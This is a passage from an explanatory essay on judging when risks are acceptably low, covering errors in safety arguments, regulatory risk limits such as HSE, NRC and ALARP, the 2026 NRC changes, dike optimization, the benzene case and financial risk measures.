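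The case for safety did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare. After correcting for this, they calculated a bound of one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original, so the reassuring conclusion still held.

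That outcome bears on the least certain number in the formula, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If it is one in a billion, the total in the example stays close to one in a billion. If it is 1 in 10, the total is 1 in 10,000. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the overall probability of disaster had to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be "overly bold" to assume this without a substantive argument, but they admitted that nobody had much idea what the number was. Their calculation is a good reason to ask for more checking, but it gives little reason to think that the collider was dangerous.

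Making a very small calculated probability even smaller should not change a reader's estimate of the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written the main analysis of black holes at the CERN collider, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. If he had said 1 in 10²⁰, the estimate should have been the same, because either figure is negligible beside the chance of a mistake in the calculation.

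One objection to this reasoning is that a hidden mistake could equally mean that the true risk is lower. But the true risk can be only slightly lower than a figure like one in a billion, while it can be much higher. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues replied that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also applied the reasoning to their own paper, concluding that a reader who thinks it 90% likely to be wrong should still raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

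Adding a second, independent argument helps far more than making the first more precise. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Both are flawed only one time in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. The black-hole analysis combined arguments in this way. The first was that any black holes would quickly evaporate. The second was that, if they didn't, they could not shed their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced harmful ones here. If both arguments failed, black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. But one flaw can undermine two arguments, just as one flood can disable two pumps in the same room. If a tenth of the flaws in the example affect both arguments, the total risk is about one in 10 million,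 fifty times the total for independent arguments.

Safety engineers have applied similar arithmetic to certification. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider an assessor who is 99% sure that a system's probability of failure per use is at most one in a billion, and who believes that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000 if that claim is wrong. The expected risk is then at most about 1 in 100,000. Tightening the claim to one in a trillion would barely change this limit, but raising the assessor's confidence to 99.9% would reduce it by a factor of ten.

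Use without accidents also brings the figure down. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the most worrying possibility left is a failure probability of around 1 in 1,000, because a much worse system would probably have failed by then and a much better one is less dangerous. So an assessor who starts out 80% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, and who assumes nothing about how bad the system is if that claim is wrong, can put the risk of failure on the next use at no more than about 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues take this as support for introducing new systems in small numbers and watching for near misses.

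### Scenarios missing from the list

Some critics of the Reactor Safety Study said they were worried about accidents nobody had thought of, not the ones on its list. Kaplan and Garrick replied that this alone was not a reason to reject reactors, since a risk analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. They still thought the critics had a point, and proposed adding a category called "other" to the list and asking what probability it should have. No accident in that category has happened, because analysts would have listed it if it had. Kaplan and Garrick treated this as ordinary evidence and used Bayes' theorem to update the category's probability.

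However, the answer depends mostly on the prior. For the chemical plant with two backup pumps, the listed scenarios add up to one overheating in 90,000 years. Suppose such plants have run for 10,000 years in all without an unlisted accident. An assessor who started by treating every rate as equally likely would put the "other" category at 1 in 10,000 per year, nine times the total for the listed scenarios. To get a much lower figure, the assessor must already believe that analysts seldom miss anything important.

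The count for "other" is also a poor guide, because analysts move each surprise onto the list once it has happened, which returns the count to zero however often the industry has been surprised. A better guide is how often earlier lists turned out to be incomplete. The American regulator's reactor models failed to capture 30% of significant near misses. If those were as dangerous on average as the rest, analysts should add about 40% to the listed total.

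### Designing for what nobody foresaw

Engineers guarded against unknown failures long before anyone tried to estimate their probability. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes four principles that many fields of engineering share, and argues that a design that only minimizes the calculated risk can neglect the unknown failures these principles are meant to guard against.

*Inherently safe design* removes a hazard instead of containing it. A chemist who finds a way to run a reaction at low pressure no longer needs to know how often high-pressure vessels burst. *Negative feedback* shuts a system down when something goes wrong, whatever the cause. The dead man's handle stops a train whether the driver has fallen asleep or had a heart attack.

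Engineers use *safety factors* when they, for example, build a bridge to hold twice its greatest expected load. By the standard account, these factors protect against five things: heavier loads than the designer foresaw, worse materials than the designer foresaw, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Probability distributions can describe the loads and materials, at least where there are enough data. Hansson argues that the other three are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and that no calculation gives a good probability for them.

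Möller, Hansson and Peterson disagreed with Macpherson about the extra protections called *multiple independent barriers*. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. The usual standards of probabilistic risk assessment don't require all three barriers, but if the copper fails for a reason nobody thought of, the clay may still hold the waste. The Titanic's designers divided its hull into sixteen watertight compartments, of which four could flood without danger. The ship carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board because people believed it was unsinkable, and 1,500 people died.

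Hansson then imagines a new ship that really does seem unsinkable. An analyst calculates that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save, and recommends leaving them off. Hansson thinks a good engineer should refuse, because the calculation may be wrong. He doubts that anyone could adjust a calculation for the possibility of its own error. Ord and colleagues' formula is meant to make this adjustment, and it suits this case well. If allowing for a flawed analysis raises the estimated probability of sinking a thousandfold, as in their example, the lifeboats cost about a million dollars per expected life saved. An analyst who relies only on probabilities can therefore recommend lifeboats too, which is roughly what we would expect from Macpherson's explanation.

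The lifeboats still have an advantage over the corrected calculation because they work even if the estimated chance of error is wrong. Human behavior, for example, is hard to model. Drivers who get better brakes sometimes drive faster or brake later, which offsets part of the benefit. Hansson worried that the growing use of probabilistic assessment would lead engineers to give less attention to dangers that haven't been quantified.

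But his argument for lifeboats has no natural stopping point. The calculation that justified them may also be wrong, and so may the one for a second set of lifeboats or a rescue ship a mile behind. Every extra barrier costs money that could save lives elsewhere, and barriers that share a weakness add little protection, as the flooded generators at Fukushima showed. To decide when to stop, the engineer needs at least a rough idea of how likely the analysis is to be wrong and how bad things would be if it were, and also needs to know how much risk is acceptable.

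## Deciding when a risk is low enough to call safe

Risk is a matter of degree, but somebody has to turn it into a yes-or-no decision. However precisely an engineer estimates the risk of a bridge, the county must either open it to traffic or close it, and a regulator must either grant a permit or refuse it.

### Weighing the risk against the benefit

Suppose an activity would bring a benefit worth B and has a probability p of causing a loss L. Refusing the permit brings neither. Granting it brings B − pL on average, so the simplest rule is to grant it if

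pL < B, or equivalently p < B/L

The highest acceptable probability of harm per year is B/L, the yearly benefit divided by the loss if the harm occurs, so it differs from case to case. Suppose two firms each want to store a chemical that has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of exploding and doing £50 million of damage. The expected loss is £5,000 a year for both. One firm uses the chemical to make a medicine worth £200,000 a year to its patients, so it gets a permit. The other would save only £2,000 a year by using the chemical instead of a harmless substitute, so it doesn't get one.

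The calculation assumes that refusal leads to no harm, which is rarely true. Fischhoff (1994) points out in *Acceptable Risk* that people choose between courses of action rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. The county's bridge, for example, causes about 0.0015 expected deaths a year. If a million cars cross it each year and closing it would send them on a five-mile detour, they would drive 5 million extra miles. At the British rate of 2 deaths per billion miles, the detour would cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, nearly seven times as many as keeping the bridge open.

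A regulator using this rule has to put a price on deaths and let a gain to one group outweigh a death in another. Few regulators apply it openly. Many instead limit the probability of harm, whatever the benefit. British law requires employers to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Dutch mathematicians have calculated the best height for a dike by minimizing the combined cost of floods and flood defenses.

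### Fixed limits

A failure that would destroy an airliner must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators reached this figure by rough arithmetic. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which made one per 10 million hours for all such faults together. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible faults of this kind and divided the total equally among them, giving one in a billion for each.

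The limit thus applies to each type of failure, and the limit for the whole aircraft is about a hundred times looser. As in the simple rule, the allowed probability is higher when the loss is smaller. It can be as high as 1 in 10 million per hour for a failure that could kill a few of the people on board, and 1 in 100,000 for one that only makes the crew's work much harder. Since nobody can test an aircraft for billions of hours, manufacturers have to rely largely on analysis to show that they meet these limits.

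Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, developed its limits for nuclear power stations in the late 1980s and later extended them to other industries. It regards a yearly risk of death as intolerable if it is above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It calls a yearly risk below about 1 in a million "broadly acceptable". Risks in between are "tolerable" only if the operator has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's guideline for societal risk is that an accident killing 50 or more people at one site should have a probability below 1 in 5,000 per year.

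In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals that compare the risks from reactors with other risks people face. For people living close to a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Their risk of a fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. These are goals for the industry, and individual plants don't have to prove they meet them. The NRC's staff have often used a simpler benchmark, a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

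American agencies have also set limits for chemicals that cause cancer, and the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* compares these limits. The table converts all these figures to a yearly risk for one person, assuming a 45-year working life and a 70-year lifetime.

| Limit or goal | As the regulator states it | Risk per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, most that is tolerable for workers | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 |
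| HSE, most that is tolerable for the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), benchmark for a significant cancer risk at work | 1 in 1,000 per working life | 1 in 45,000 |
| NRC, cancer near a reactor | 0.1% of the risk from other causes | about 1 in 500,000 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), cancer in the most exposed person | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 1 in 700,000 |
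| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million per year | 1 in a million |
| NRC, prompt death near a reactor | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | about 1 in 2 million |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cancer from food additives | 1 in a million per lifetime | 1 in 70 million |

The strictest figure is 70,000 times lower than the loosest. HSE's limit for workers and OSHA's benchmark are both "1 in 1,000", but they differ by a factor of 45 because HSE's is per year and OSHA's is per 45-year working life. Very few jobs come near HSE's limit, but someone who spent 45 years at it would have a 4.4% chance of dying from the work.

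Some of the differences are deliberate. According to the National Academies, regulators presume that workers will accept more risk than other people because they are paid. The EPA has repeatedly refused to set one limit for everything it regulates. Benefits affect even the "fixed" limits. The FDA usually insists on 1 in a million, but it allowed an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 from PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, in fish because the contamination was everywhere and fish is a useful food.

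Fischhoff argues that no reasonable person would want to live by a single acceptable level of risk, and that society shouldn't either. But he explains why so many people want one. A single level gives designers a clear target, lets officials check compliance without making a new ethical decision each time, and lets the public see whether a regulator is protecting them without understanding the technology.

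### Changes to American nuclear rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reform its rules, but the largest change to its risk limits so far comes from a project Congress started in 2019. The NRC published the resulting framework, Part 53, on March 30, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Developers of new reactors can use it instead of the existing rules.

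According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, applicants under Part 53 propose their own measures of overall risk and their own targets for them, then use probabilistic risk assessment to show that the design meets those targets. This lets a developer choose measures that suit an unusual reactor, since "core damage" means little in a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. But the applicant also drafts the standard that the NRC will judge it by, so how strict that standard is depends largely on how hard the NRC pushes back. Some limits are still fixed. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) mentions a limit of 25 rem for a person who spends two hours near the plant during the accidents it must be designed to withstand, which is 250 times the dose that a member of the public may receive in a year of normal operation.

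On July 1, 2026, the NRC made a more controversial proposal: to keep its fixed limits on radiation doses but drop the requirement that doses also be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). American nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories have had to meet both requirements for fifty years. In place of ALARA, facilities would have to take more precautions as workers' doses approached the limits, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). Inspectors would check compliance with the limits but no longer ask whether a plant's ALARA goals were strict enough, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. In late August, the NRC was still preparing to abandon it, according to Brumfiel's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026).

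The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change only removes ambiguity. The commission argues that its limits are far below the doses associated with health effects, and that plants have their own reasons to keep doses low, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. A consultant who supports the change complained to the Associated Press that ALARA had made regulation a "moving target". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases, though still below the limits.

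The NRC's dose limits rest on the linear no-threshold model, as the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) points out. In this model, the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is entirely harmless, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the limits are enough by themselves. The public limit is 100 millirem a year, about ten chest X-rays. At the commonly used rate of a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert (100,000 millirem), a year at the limit adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000, fifty times what HSE calls broadly acceptable. If a plant could halve that dose with a cheap shield, ALARA would require the shield and a limit alone would not. The NRC's supporters have a better argument if they say that inspectors have demanded expensive reductions in tiny doses, but that is a reason to define when a plant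 has done enough, as British law has tried to do since 1949.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A coal miner named Edwards died when the side of an underground road collapsed on him. The law required mine owners to make such roads secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable", and the National Coal Board argued that it would cost too much to prop up every road in every mine. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal found for his widow because the Board had to consider the road in question and had not shown that supporting it would have cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith said the test was to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may leave a risk alone only if the money, time and trouble are in "gross disproportion" to it.

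This became the principle that risks must be *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 applies it to nearly every British employer and makes the employer prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

Suppose a factory could fit guards to its machines that would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 50 workers by 1 in 100,000, and that the guards would last 20 years. They would prevent

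50 × 20 × 0.00001 = 0.01 expected deaths

British government departments value preventing a death at a little over £2 million, so the guards are worth somewhat more than £20,000, ignoring injuries. The factory must fit them if they cost £15,000, but need not if they cost £500,000.

A cost of £50,000 is harder to judge, because it exceeds the benefit but perhaps not grossly. The statute gives no figure for gross disproportion. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested that a measure could cost up to three times its benefit for risks to workers, and from two to ten times for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk was. With a factor of three, the factory would have to spend up to about £60,000, so it should buy the guards. One reason to require spending more than the benefit is that the employer saves the money while the workers bear the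 risk. Another is that the employer may underestimate the risk.

An activity can fail ALARP even when its risk is small. Falling masonry from the bridge is expected to cause 0.001 deaths a year, or 0.02 over twenty years, and preventing them is worth about £40,000. If a £10,000 net would catch the masonry, the county must install it, even though the bridge is already safer than the detour. This is because ALARP compares the bridge with a better bridge, rather than with no bridge as the simple rule does.

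The opposite problem arises when a risk is high but very expensive to reduce. An old mine where one worker in 200 dies each year might already have every precaution that passes the test. Under ALARP alone, it could stay open. HSE therefore also applies its upper limit, so a mine with an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 must reduce the risk or close, whatever the cost.

### Choosing the height of a dike

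In 1953, the North Sea broke through the dikes of the southwestern Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The government set up a committee to plan new defenses, and the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out how high a dike should be. His method, published in 1956, calculates an acceptable probability of flooding instead of requiring one as an input.

Suppose the yearly probability of a flood is now p₀, and that raising the dike by h meters reduces it to p₀e^(−ah), where a describes how quickly very high seas become rarer. A flood causes a loss W, so the expected loss is Wp₀e^(−ah) a year. To compare future losses with money spent today, Van Dantzig discounted them at a rate d. A constant yearly loss that continues forever is then worth the yearly amount divided by d. If each extra meter costs k, the total cost is

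C(h) = kh + Wp₀e^(−ah) / d

The first term grows with the height and the second shrinks. The total is lowest where one more centimeter of dike costs exactly as much as it saves, which is where the derivative is zero:

k − aWp₀e^(−ah) / d = 0

Solving for h gives

h = (1/a) ln(aWp₀ / (dk))

Suppose p₀ is 0.01, a is 2.6 per meter, W is 20 billion guilders, d is 3% and k is 200 million guilders per meter. The best height is then 1.7 meters above the present dike, and a flood would be expected about once in 8,700 years.

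| Meters added | Building cost (million guilders) | Discounted flood losses (million) | Total (million) | Yearly chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6,667 | 6,667 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 495 | 695 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1.7 | 343 | 77 | 420 | 1 in 8,700 |
| 2.5 | 500 | 10 | 510 | 1 in 67,000 |

An engineer who is unsure of the numbers should build too high rather than too low. Building 0.8 meters too high wastes 90 million guilders, while building 0.7 meters too low costs an extra 275 million on average.

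At the best height, the yearly probability of a flood is dk/(aW). This doesn't depend on the original probability p₀, so two towns with the same W, a, d and k should end up equally well protected, even if one starts with a much worse dike. The probability is inversely proportional to the loss W. If a flood would do twice as much damage, the acceptable probability halves to about 1 in 17,000, but the dike needs to be only another 27 centimeters higher.

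Van Dantzig's calculation can include lives in W. If a flood would kill 10,000 people and the committee valued each life at 2 million guilders, W would double. Somebody has to choose the value of a life and the discount rate. Cutting the discount rate from 3% to 1% would raise the dike by another 42 centimeters and reduce the flood risk to 1 in 26,000. A British judge who required spending of up to three times the benefit would get the same height, because multiplying W by three has the same effect as dividing the discount rate by three.

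The committee recommended that the dikes of central Holland should withstand a sea level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. That figure can be checked against estimates of costs and losses, even though it is a round number. The FDA's figure of 1 in a million is not based on such a calculation. The agency first proposed 1 in 100 million and changed it after public comment.

### The benzene case

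In 1978, OSHA cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 without setting a figure for acceptable risk. The Supreme Court struck down the rule two years later. The evidence that benzene causes leukemia at 10 ppm or less was weak. Dow Chemical had found three deaths from leukemia among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been expected, and the three had apparently never breathed more than 9 ppm. Chance alone would produce three or more such deaths only about once in 900 times. But the researchers did not regard this as proof, because the men had probably worked with other carcinogens too, and none of the workers exposed to far more benzene had died of leukemia.

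OSHA expected the new benzene limit to cost industry about $266 million in equipment, around $200 million in operating expenses in the first year, and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. An industry witness calculated that this would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. If so, the recurring costs alone would come to about $100 million for each death prevented. OSHA rejected the calculation, saying that nobody could estimate the benefit precisely and that it therefore had to choose the most protective feasible limit.

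Justice Stevens required OSHA to find a significant risk before setting a limit, because many everyday activities, such as driving a car or breathing city air, carry some risk, yet most people don't consider them unsafe. In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, he added that OSHA had to show that benzene at 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk.

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be a significant risk. But if regularly breathing gasoline vapor with 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The U.S. Supreme Court left OSHA to decide where between these figures a risk becomes significant, and said that the test was not a "mathematical straitjacket". The agency could make cautious assumptions as long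 as reputable scientists supported them.

The risks in Stevens's two examples are closer than they look, because one is for a single drink of water and the other is for regularly breathing gasoline vapor. Someone who has five drinks of the water a day for seventy years takes about 128,000 of them, for a total risk of about 1 in 8,000. That is only eight times lower than the risk from the vapor. Preventing two deaths every six years, the industry's own estimate of the benefit, sounded trivial as a national total. But among about 30,000 workers, those deaths amount to a risk of 1 in 2,000 for each worker over a 45-year career, half of what Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant.

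In a dissent that three other justices joined, Justice Marshall argued that Stevens had invented the requirement that OSHA prove a risk significant before regulating it. Congress had told OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, that "no employee" suffered material harm from toxic substances, and had not mentioned such a requirement. Leukemia can take over twenty years to appear, and employers had only recently brought exposures down toward 10 ppm, so the data needed to settle the question would not exist for a long time. He argued that requiring a number before then would either stop OSHA from acting or push it into presenting guesses as science. Marshall also thought that whether a risk is tolerable is partly a policy question, which courts should leave to the agency.

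By 1987, OSHA had more data and found the risk significant. OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) again set the limit at 1 ppm, which is still in force. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimates that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 will eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukemia. The range is wide because the estimate draws on three studies of workers that gave different estimates of benzene's danger. Even the low end is ten times the roughly three deaths implied by the industry witness's figure for that period. Marshall was therefore right to worry about delay, but his fear that the decision might prevent OSHA from regulating carcinogens did not come true. The test is still in use. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected an industry challenge to OSHA's limit on silica dust, including an objection to the finding that the risk was significant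 (D.C. Circuit's *North America's Building Trade Unions v. OSHA* (2017)).

The 1987 limit did not make benzene safe by Stevens's standard. According to The Synergist (2016), a magazine for industrial hygienists, OSHA predicted that 10 in every 1,000 workers exposed to 1 ppm would die from it. The National Academies give a range of 5 to 16 in every 1,000. Workers in a factory that complies with the law can therefore face about ten times the risk that Stevens gave as an example of a significant risk. OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm because it did not think industry could feasibly go lower.

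### Acceptable without being safe

OSHA has called the risks that remain at its limits acceptable, but has not claimed that they are insignificant. Macpherson thinks that acceptable and insignificant risks are different, and that definitions of safety as acceptable risk fail for this reason. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on what people gain by taking it, which has no bearing on safety. A patient who will otherwise die within a year may sensibly agree to an operation that kills one patient in twenty, but the surgeon would be lying if she called the operation safe. Conversely, a prank with a one in a million chance of killing a stranger may be safe by most standards and still be wrong, because nobody gains anything that matters.

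A defender of the standard definition could reply that any threshold for "safe" is arbitrary unless it takes benefits and costs into account. Comparing a risk with everyday ones, as the NRC and Stevens did, doesn't entirely avoid considering benefits, since people accept the risks of driving because they want to get somewhere. But Macpherson's objection doesn't require a precise threshold. A regulator can permit an activity because its benefits are large, and say so, without calling it safe. For benzene, it could accurately describe 1 ppm as "the lowest limit that industry can meet" rather than wrongly calling it safe.

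Koopman complains that the carmakers' definition of safety, "absence of unreasonable risk", rules out only cars dangerous enough for a recall. This complaint is partly about who has to prove what. A new version of self-driving software that has covered 50 million miles without a death could still have a death rate more than four times that of human drivers. Nobody could justifiably call it safe on that record, yet a regulator would have no grounds to recall it. Carmakers could answer that selling a car on so little evidence is itself an unreasonable risk, so the definition is strong enough. But that answer works only if they treat missing evidence as a reason not to sell. In the benzene case, Stevens put the burden of proof on the regulator, so gaps in the evidence helped the companies. British employers, by contrast, have to prove that they have done enough, so missing evidence counts against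 them.

### Who bears the risk

Macpherson connects the difference between safety and acceptability to a disagreement in ethics. Consequentialists judge an action by its overall results. Deontologists think people also have duties to individuals, which might include not endangering a neighbor for the sake of a larger gain to others.

Suppose a plant saves each of 100,000 customers £100 a year and gives each of its 100 nearest neighbors a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident. The benefit is £10 million a year. The expected harm is 0.01 deaths a year, or £20,000 at £2 million per death. The benefit is 500 times the harm, so the plant passes the simple rule. But each neighbor bears a risk valued at £200 a year and saves at most £100 as a customer.

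Cost-benefit analysts often defend such a plant by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Fischhoff objects that the winners don't have to compensate anyone, and that the same people may lose every time. He proposes calling a technology acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. The plant fails this test, but it could pass by taking slightly more than £100 a year off each neighbor's electricity bill. That would cost a little over £10,000 in total, about a thousandth of the benefit.

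The proposal is harder to apply when millions of people are affected. Fischhoff admits that nobody can ask them all, and suggests finding out which trade-offs most people would accept if they understood them. This would overrule someone with an unusual dread of chemicals, which weakens the promise to protect everyone. A limit on individual risk is a cruder way to protect the same people. Fischhoff notes that it also doesn't account for whether people chose the risk. It treats a worker who lives by the factory gate for the cheap housing and short commute the same as a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived.

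The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Risk Acceptance* (2011) cites an estimate that people accept about 1,000 times more risk when they choose it, as in mountain climbing, than when someone else imposes it. HSE allows workers only ten times the risk it allows the public. The smaller factor seems wiser, because many people don't know the risks they are running, and a worker with no other job offers has little choice.

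### Just above and just below the limit

Any fixed limit treats nearly identical cases very differently. Suppose a regulator allows plants to impose a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 10,000 on each neighbor, and two plants with 100 neighbors each apply. The first has an estimated risk of 0.9 in 10,000 and the second 1.1 in 10,000. The difference amounts to one death every 500 years, and either estimate could be wrong by a factor of five. Yet only the first plant opens. The second plant's analysts also have a strong incentive to revise their assumptions until their estimate falls below the limit.

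Every yes-or-no decision has a boundary, and a known boundary at least lets a company plan. Regulators can also limit how much a company's obligations change at that boundary. OSHA's 1978 benzene rule required nothing further of workplaces below 0.5 ppm, regular air tests and medical examinations between 0.5 and 1 ppm, and changes to the plant only above 1 ppm. ALARP has a similar effect in Britain, since a plant just below the upper limit still has to make every improvement that is reasonably practicable. Its owner therefore gains much less by underestimating the risk than if meeting the limit were enough.

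The regulator also has to specify which estimate must be below the limit. Suppose the county closes any bridge with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of collapsing. The engineer's best estimate for the old bridge is 1 in 100,000, which passes. The upper bound from 20,000 bridge-years without a collapse is 1 in 6,700, which fails. Using best estimates will keep open some bridges that are more dangerous than estimated, but using upper bounds will close many sound ones for lack of data.

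## Safe investments: the chance and size of a loss

An investor looking for something safe has the same problem as the county with its bridge, except that the harm is a loss of money. In 1952 the Cambridge economist A. D. Roy proposed a rule for this problem in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets*. Economists usually advised people to maximize expected utility, but Roy doubted that anyone who asked for help would be grateful for that advice. He thought people mostly wanted to avoid disaster.

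### Roy's rule

The investor first names a disaster level, d, such as the amount of savings below which she would lose her house. She then chooses the portfolio that is least likely to end the year at or below d. To do this exactly, she would need to know the probability of every outcome, but Roy assumed that she could estimate only each portfolio's mean value, m, and standard deviation, σ.

Those two numbers are enough for an upper limit on the probability of disaster. The variance, σ², is the average squared distance from the mean. If outcomes at least k away from the mean have a total probability P, they alone contribute at least k²P to that average. So σ² is at least k²P, and P is at most σ²/k². This is Chebyshev's inequality, and it holds for a distribution of any shape. A portfolio that ends at d or below is at least m − d away from its mean, so

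P(value ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (m − d)²

The limit is lowest for the portfolio with the highest value of

(m − d) / σ

This has the same form as the engineer's reliability index for a beam, with the portfolio's value as the strength and d as a load that is known exactly. The table applies it to two invented funds.

| | Bond fund | Share fund |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 5% | 8% |
| Standard deviation | 5% | 12% |
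| Roy's ratio, if disaster is losing 10% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Chebyshev limit on the probability | 11% | 44% |
| Probability if returns follow a bell curve | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| Roy's ratio, if disaster is earning less than 4% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Probability if returns follow a bell curve | 42% | 37% |

The bond fund is much safer for someone who can't afford to lose a tenth of her savings, but the share fund is slightly safer for someone who needs a return of 4% to pay a debt. Which fund is safer therefore depends on d.

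The Chebyshev limit is loose because it has to cover every distribution, and it is useless for ratios below 1. If d is the return on cash, Roy's ratio becomes the Sharpe ratio, a common score for fund managers. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) adapts the rule to returns that don't follow a bell curve, and its version equals the Sharpe ratio when returns do follow one.

The safety-first rule also needs a condition. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, require that expected wealth be no lower than the disaster level. Suppose a man has £1,000 and must repay £2,000 tomorrow. A savings account is certain to leave him short, while betting it all on red at roulette gives him nearly an even chance of repaying the debt. Without the condition, the rule would favour the bet.

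A second weakness is that the rule ignores how far below d the result might fall. It treats two funds as equally safe if each has a 2% chance of disaster, even if one would then lose 11% and the other would lose everything.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Roy's investor fixes the size of the loss and looks for its probability. Banks usually do the reverse. The *value at risk* at 95% is the smallest loss that has at most a 5% chance of being exceeded. *Expected shortfall* at 95% is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases.

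Suppose a bond has a 4% chance of defaulting, in which case its owner loses 100. The chance of losing anything is below 5%, so the value at risk is 0. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% with a loss of 100 and another 1% with no loss, so the expected shortfall is

(0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = 80

Now add a second bond of the same kind, independent of the first. Both default with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%, and exactly one defaults with probability 7.68%. The chance of some loss is 7.84%, which is above 5%, so the value at risk jumps to 100. The worst 5% of cases are the 0.16% with a loss of 200 and another 4.84% with a loss of 100, so the expected shortfall is

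(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 ≈ 103

An investor could instead put the same money into a double holding of the first bond.

| Holding | Chance of losing 200 | Value at risk, 95% | Expected shortfall, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Two independent bonds | 0.16% | 100 | 103 |
| Twice as much of one bond | 4% | 0 | 160 |

The double holding looks perfectly safe when measured by value at risk, and the pair looks dangerous, although the double holding is 25 times as likely to lose everything. Expected shortfall ranks the pair as safer.

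In 1999 the mathematicians Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath set out four conditions that a sensible measure of financial risk should meet. Doubling a position should double its risk. A position that never does worse than another should not have a higher risk. Adding cash should reduce the risk by the amount of cash. Finally, the risk of two positions together should be no greater than the sum of their separate risks (*subadditivity*). Value at risk fails this last condition, since the combined risk of 100 is more than the separate risks of 0 + 0, while expected shortfall meets it, since 103 is less than 80 + 80.

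Subadditivity lets a bank manager give each trading desk a limit and know that the bank's total risk is no more than the sum of the limits. It matters to supervisors because without it a bank can reduce its measured risk by splitting itself in two. Value at risk is subadditive too when losses follow a bell curve. It fails to be subadditive mainly for positions with a small chance of a large loss, such as a bond that either pays or defaults.

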